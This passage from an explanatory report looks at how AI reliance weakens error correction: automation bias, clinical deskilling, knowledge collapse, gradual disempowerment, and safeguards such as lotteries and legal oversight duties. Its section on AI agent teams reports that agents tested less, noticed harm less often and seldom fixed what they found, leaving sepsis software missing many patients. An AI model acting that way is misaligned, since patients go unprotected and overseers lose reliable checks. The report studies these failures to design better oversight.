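| With AI advice and payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

The fall in "I don't know" matters because an officer who admits to being unsure gives head office a reason to review the case. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the assistant's answers right or wrong. People accepted its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

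Experts doing their own jobs may check AI advice more carefully than people solving puzzles online, who have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no automation bias, all of which gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies of that kind did find bias, but it was much weaker than in studies that paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. Incorrect advice can still mislead experts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals did far better with correct AI advice, but significantly worse with incorrect advice than with none. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment were also making familiar kinds of decisions.

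### Skill

Even an attentive reviewer must be able to recognize a mistake, and that ability may fade without practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

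This was an observational study, so the software may not have caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors tended to use the software for certain kinds of patient. A seasonal effect or an existing trend could also have contributed. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

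| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, although three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

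Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is less reassuring for hospitals that keep the software, because their doctors need to notice its mistakes while using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

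AI assistance also catches human mistakes. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomized trials consistently show doctors find more adenomas and miss fewer with it, especially very small ones. Suppose the software raises a hospital's detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent when it is on, but doctors' reliance on it lowers the rate to 22 per cent when it is off. The hospital still finds more adenomas overall than it did without the software, as long as the software is on for more than half of its procedures. The greater danger is a fault that nobody notices, such as an update that makes the software miss one type of growth.

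The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A hospital could therefore get good results from junior doctors using AI and still need specialists to catch the AI's errors.

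### Knowledge collapse

Individual skill draws on knowledge that other people have worked out and shared. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) argues that AI could narrow this shared knowledge. Language models tend to produce answers near the "centre" of their training data. If those answers are much easier to get than unusual ones, people may stop looking for the unusual ones, which would leave later models with fewer to learn from.

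*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which can operate even when the AI's advice is excellent.

1. A good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor has to understand shares and bonds, and also know how much risk they can afford. In the model, knowing one's own situation is useless without general knowledge.
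2. People learn both through the same effort. They do it for their own benefit, but what they learn also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.
4. An AI system gives each person accurate advice about their own situation. People sensibly make less effort, and add less to general knowledge.
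5. With less general knowledge, effort is less rewarding, so the next generation makes even less.

If *X* measures how precise general knowledge is, *A* is what people's efforts add, and *S* is how much the world changes, the next generation starts with a level *X*′ given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *A*) + *S*

Suppose *S* is 0.05 and *A* is 1. General knowledge then stays steady at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice cuts what people add from 1 to 0.5, general knowledge gradually falls to about 2.9. Effort is now less rewarding, so people add even less and general knowledge falls further.

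#### When the decline doesn't stop

General knowledge disappears completely only if people's effort responds so strongly to rewards that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4 per cent (an elasticity above 4).

When very little general knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

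Even with an elasticity above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it if the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge collapses no matter how much there was at the start. With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge never collapses completely, but more accurate AI still reduces it. Under a further technical condition, people's long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model.

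An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would have to cut learning by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards can make effort less elastic. A trainee doctor, for example, has to complete the required years of study however good the hospital's AI is.

#### Objections to the model

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical people in separate generations. In real societies, generations overlap and people want different things, so older people can pass on what they know and some people will study a subject whether or not it pays. Robbins argues that including these differences would change the model's main results about stability.

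The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. This is doubtful, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extended version, AI also generates knowledge but is an imperfect substitute for human learning. Some general knowledge then remains even when human effort disappears.

People may also notice that AI has failed them and go back to learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which people can escape the trap this way. But they have to discover the failure first, which is difficult without feedback. Participants who received none kept trusting a model that was always wrong.

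The best-known evidence of a decline in public knowledge sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 per cent fall in knowledge sharing there and concludes that collapse is a real danger but not inevitable. Some of the missing questions may already have been answered on the site, in which case the figure overstates the public's loss.

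A second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, addresses centralization more directly. It compares one global AI system that pools everyone's beliefs with specialized systems that each learn from nearby people or a single topic. The specialized systems reliably improved learning. Replacing them with the global system made people worse informed about at least one thing.

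### Power

Someone who notices and understands a mistake may still be unable to get it corrected. One compliance officer explained Robodebt's fault to her superiors and was ignored. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing, lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that human operators have the authority to decide.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Companies need staff, who could strike, and customers with wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, people could keep their votes and still lose much of their influence.

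The main historical comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or other outside income. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep powerful groups and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

Whether people can overrule an AI system is a separate question from whether the system is accurate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Suppose an AI system calculates every pension exactly as the law requires. If the government unfairly halves pensions in one region, the system will calculate the halved pensions just as exactly. Human clerks might have leaked the plan, gone on strike or delayed the payments. Replacing them with the system reduces clerical errors but also makes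 the government's own mistakes harder to resist.

Individual firms and governments may find it hard to keep people in charge, because they could lose out to rivals that hand decisions to AI. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are protected from poverty but depend more on the government than it does on them.

One objection is that the economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that their influence on one another can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. The researchers expect similar pressures to reduce people's influence in all three at once.

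Being heard also depends less on being needed than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they are in place first. China's government, however, depended on villagers for grain in 1959 and still let millions of them starve. Being needed is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment, though it may still help.

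So far, the evidence for this argument is mostly historical analogy. According to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so that measure shows no loss of economic leverage yet. They suggest also tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Wages alone could mislead, because in their scenario wages rise early in automation and collapse only later.

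## Which safeguards keep errors correctable?

People lose some of their power to make an organization listen when it no longer needs their work. Safeguards can replace part of that power, but most protect only one step of correction: noticing a mistake, reporting it to someone who can act, or reversing it. A stop button, for instance, doesn't help a bank that hasn't noticed its model is wrong.

### More than one way in

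One proposal is to make sure that no single system can shut people out. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as a situation in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. The paper builds on Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decision points people must pass to reach something they want. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and strictly excludes those who fail. If one bank rejects everyone with a gap in winter income, a boat owner can go to another bank. If every bank adopts the rule, the bottleneck becomes severe, and Jain and colleagues think society should loosen the bottleneck even if the banks have legitimate reasons for the rule.

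Buying models from different suppliers is not enough to provide pluralism in this sense, because ten banks with ten different models could still all refuse the same people. A single algorithm could provide it in theory. In the paper's hypothetical society, one algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year.

A regulator who took this view would count the people whom every bank refuses, not the number of suppliers. That would help the regulator notice errors, since a cluster of boat owners among them would be a warning sign. But banks would have to share records of their refusals, which raises privacy and competition problems.

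### A lottery for borderline cases

A bank can also ease a bottleneck by making some decisions at random. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness can call for a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51 and 49 per cent, a rule that always favours the higher figure gives the second patient no chance of getting the kidney, despite an almost equal claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is far stronger, since the weaker one might win. The paper therefore suggests drawing lots only among borderline cases.

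Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and enough money for 250 loans.

1. The model ranks the applicants, and the top 125 get loans.
2. The next 250, ranked 126 to 375, enter a lottery for the other 125 loans. Higher scores can get slightly better odds, but each person has roughly an even chance.
3. The bank refuses the remaining 625.

If three banks use the same ranking with a fixed cut-off, they all refuse the same 750 people. If they hold separate lotteries for the middle group of 250, each person in that group has a one-in-eight chance of losing all three. About 31 of them would be refused everywhere, along with the 625 people ranked below them, so the total falls to about 656. A boat owner ranked 300th, who would have been refused by every bank under the cut-off, now has a seven-in-eight chance of an offer. Someone ranked 200th, who would have been guaranteed a loan, now has the same seven-in-eight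 chance.

Under the lottery, each bank loses some good borrowers. If 90 per cent of applicants just above the old cut-off would repay and 86 per cent of those just below it would, the bank gets two or three extra defaults among its 250 loans. In return, it gets repayment records for about 62 people it would otherwise have refused, and those records can reveal wrongful refusals.

In the paper's simulations, lotteries that lowered the share of successful choices by about 2 percentage points reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 per cent, provided there were at least three decision-makers. Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those likely to be out of work for at least a year. There, a lottery like the one above lowered the share of successful choices by 0.8 percentage points.

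Drawing lots led to a smaller loss where the prediction was uncertain than around the cut-off. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to people whom all 11 selected, and held a lottery among those only some selected. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the same amount of chance around the cut-off.

Lotteries do less for applicants if each person accepts only one loan and the banks lend the rest of their money further down the list. In the example, 750 people then get loans with or without a lottery. A borderline lottery also does nothing for a boat owner whom the winter-income rule has pushed down to 900th place. For such people, the paper tests a separate lottery among the fifth of applicants who least resemble anyone in the training data, but it allocated only 1 to 3 per cent of the places this way. With 250 loans,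 1 per cent is two or three loans for 200 people, so the bank gains a little evidence but each applicant has hardly any chance.

Jain and colleagues don't regard the inconsistency of human officials as a substitute for lotteries, because prejudice can make many officials reject the same people. They rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant on the facts.

### Can one set of records produce independent models?

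A lottery leaves the models' mistakes as they are. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one set of records can train several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. (This is Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture.)

A model can misjudge an applicant because the records it was trained on are unrepresentative or because of random choices during training, such as its starting values. A grid for one applicant can separate the two causes. Each row is one set of random choices, each column is one possible set of records, and each cell shows whether the resulting model judges the applicant correctly.

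The main theorem applies when the cells in each row mostly agree, so that changing the records rarely changes the answer. If 10 per cent of all cells are wrong, at most 20 per cent of rows can have more than half their cells wrong. The developer has only one set of records, and therefore one column, but most of the cells in that column are probably right. The developer can move to another row by training again with new random choices, and will probably get a correct answer.

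Let *q* be the chance that one model misjudges the applicant, which must be below one half. Let *ρ* be the chance that two sets of records give different answers with the same random choices. For most sets of records (a share of at least 1 − √*ρ*), the chance that all *k* models are wrong is at most

(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

With *q* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.01, the probability that five models all fail is at most 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If each model were trained on a separate set of records, the probability would be one in 100,000.

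A second theorem, by Cohen and colleagues, shows that in the worst case only more data can reduce the failures that all models share because of gaps in their training sample, however many models the developer trains. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 owns a boat. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no boat owners (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and then every model trained on it may refuse them. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

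Sharing a foundation model can also make it more likely that several models all misjudge the same applicant. Suppose a foundation model is equally likely to be good or bad for an applicant. Models built on a good one never misjudge the applicant, and models built on a bad one do so 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are otherwise independent, three models with separate foundations will all misjudge the applicant once in 1,000 times, while three with the same foundation will all do so four times in 1,000.

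The first theorem depends on stability, which can require a great deal of data, so the paper recommends training each model on separate records when enough are available. The theorems also assume that every case has a fixed right answer and that the records state it correctly, but loan repayment depends partly on luck. Still, the method could help a bank notice mistakes, because the bank could send an officer every application on which its models disagree. If the bank combined the models into an ensemble, it would get only one answer per applicant, so it would have to record the disagreements separately.

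### A market that pushes back

Shared mistakes do less damage if people quickly see the consequences. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that each had to send a load of freight every day for 30 days. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose among 20 carriers.

On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 companies chose the same carrier. For a given set of carriers, all three developers' models had the same favourite. But each carrier could take only a limited weight, so many loads went to a second or third choice, and overcrowded carriers raised their prices. In the main runs, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79 per cent on the first day to 42 per cent at the end of the month. It would have been 18 per cent if the companies had chosen at random.

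This also corrected some misleading ratings. In one run, a carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It got 81 loads during the month, and its rating rose to 0.84.

The correction was expensive, since average prices rose by about 80 per cent and the companies' gains from shipping halved. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended the month with about the same share. Capacity limits therefore accounted for most of the correction, while prices affected how quickly it happened.

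The researchers then tried to prevent the crowding. Showing how much room each carrier had left reduced the top three carriers' final share from 46 to 29 per cent and doubled the companies' gains. Mixing the three developers' models reduced the share only to 41 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability made no detectable difference. But an unreliable carrier in the simulation never failed to deliver, so this doesn't show that accurate ratings are useless.

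The crowding on the first day is probably a worst case, because all 50 companies gave their models nearly identical instructions. The recovery may be a best case, because once a lorry is full, the next load is turned away that same day, while a bank can refuse boat owners for years without reaching such a limit. For banks, the nearest equivalent to showing spare capacity might be for a regulator to publish refusal rates for each type of business across all banks.

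### AI agents that check one another

Human reviewers miss many errors, so organizations may ask AI agents to check one another instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of nine on the same tasks. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that would catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

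The teams' software missed more cases than the single agent's. The share it caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, while with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was only about 1 point. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, may therefore be a poor way to predict how safely a team will do another task.

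Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. The teams tested the whole program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. These differences explained 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. Another Claude model assessed these behaviours from the agents' records, already knowing how each run had turned out.

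Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- giving the team a group chat
- telling every programmer that it was responsible for the safety of the whole program
- requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, though not with every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

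A safety lead can help with all three steps, because it has to examine the whole program and can repair the faults it finds. Colleen Taylor, who reported Robodebt's fault, had no such power. But the lead in these experiments was another copy of the same model, so it might fail to recognize the same mistakes. The study used only Claude models, and its measure of safety leaves out other things that matter, such as the lower cost of using the software that missed more patients.

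### Legal duties and rights

A company cannot cancel a legal duty the way it can dismiss its own safety lead. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or reverse a result or stop the system. When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical traits, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

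The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for areas including employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duty will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Article 14 mainly protects the ability to reverse decisions. It lets the lending officer override a refusal, but the officer still has to recognize that the refusal is wrong, and knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate the bias.

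The GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts significant decisions made solely by machine. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the consent of the person affected, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

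This right protects people's ability to report errors, and unlike a complaint to a manager, it requires someone to respond. But the boat owner has to know about the right and have time to use it. A successful challenge also leaves the rule in place for everyone else, as happened after the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. A bank could correct more mistakes by counting successful challenges for each type of applicant and reviewing any rule whose decisions were repeatedly overturned.

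### Buffers for the financial system

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that existing AI laws mostly protect individuals and do too little about failures that spread through the financial system. They think regulators already have most of the tools they need but may have to adjust them.

Some proposed safeguards would give people time to correct a mistake. Banks could hold more capital to absorb losses, and more cash or easily sold assets in case depositors withdraw money faster. Supervisors could require a bank that uses AI carelessly to hold extra capital. Central banks could prepare to lend more quickly and to more kinds of institution. Exchanges could make wider use of circuit breakers, such as the trading pauses introduced after the Flash Crash.

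Studies of existing circuit breakers suggest that they can calm trading once they take effect, but that prices may swing more as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Staggering trades over several days, as in Kohli's simulation, avoids this because there is no limit to approach. Even in good years, holding extra capital may lead banks to lend less or charge more.

Other proposals would help people notice problems. Labels could show customers when and how a financial product uses AI. Supervisors need specialist staff and, ideally, AI systems of their own, because a supervisor that relies on commercial tools may depend on the same few companies as the banks it checks. This would be expensive, so the report suggests that countries share the cost.

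Finally, the report suggests "skin in the game" rules, which would make AI suppliers bear some of the losses their systems cause and so give them a reason to act on complaints. But the law would first have to settle who is liable. Suppliers might also insure themselves, which could concentrate the risk in a few insurers.

### People and suppliers in reserve

To turn off a faulty AI system, an organization needs another way to do the work, just as American seed companies needed their older seed lines after the corn blight. The organization can keep trained staff, manual procedures and a second supplier in reserve.

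Suppose the bank used to have 200 lending officers handling 100,000 applications a year, and now keeps 20 of them at £50,000 each. This costs £1 million a year, or £10 per application. The officers will lose their skills if they have nothing to do until the model fails, so the bank could send them a random tenth of all applications and have them decide each one before they see the model's score.

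That would also help the bank notice mistakes. If one application in 100 comes from a seasonal business, the officers will see about 100 a year. If they approve 60 and the model refuses nearly all of them, head office has good reason to investigate. But 20 officers cannot know 200 towns, so the bank might do better to keep some officers in unusual places such as the fishing town.

Without the model, the officers could handle only 200 of the about 2,000 applications that arrive each week. The bank therefore needs written procedures for choosing urgent cases, and copies of its forms and customer records that staff can use when the main system is down. It also has to practise working without the model. Turning the model off for one day every three months would slow the bank down on those days, but it would reveal problems such as a missing password or an out-of-date form before an emergency.

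A second supplier can take over far more work than 20 officers can, but the bank has to pay for another contract, connect the second model to its systems and test every update. It should also send the second model some real applications, since an unused backup may not work when the bank needs it. A second supplier adds little protection if both suppliers use the same foundation model, cloud host or credit records.

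Even an independent backup supplier may not have enough capacity for every bank that needs it. If 80 per cent of banks use one supplier, the other 20 per cent use its rival, and the first supplier fails, the rival has to handle five times its usual work. Each bank's backup plan may be sensible on its own, but the plans could all fail together because they rely on the same spare capacity. Regulators could check for this by asking every bank to name its backup and adding up the demand on each supplier.
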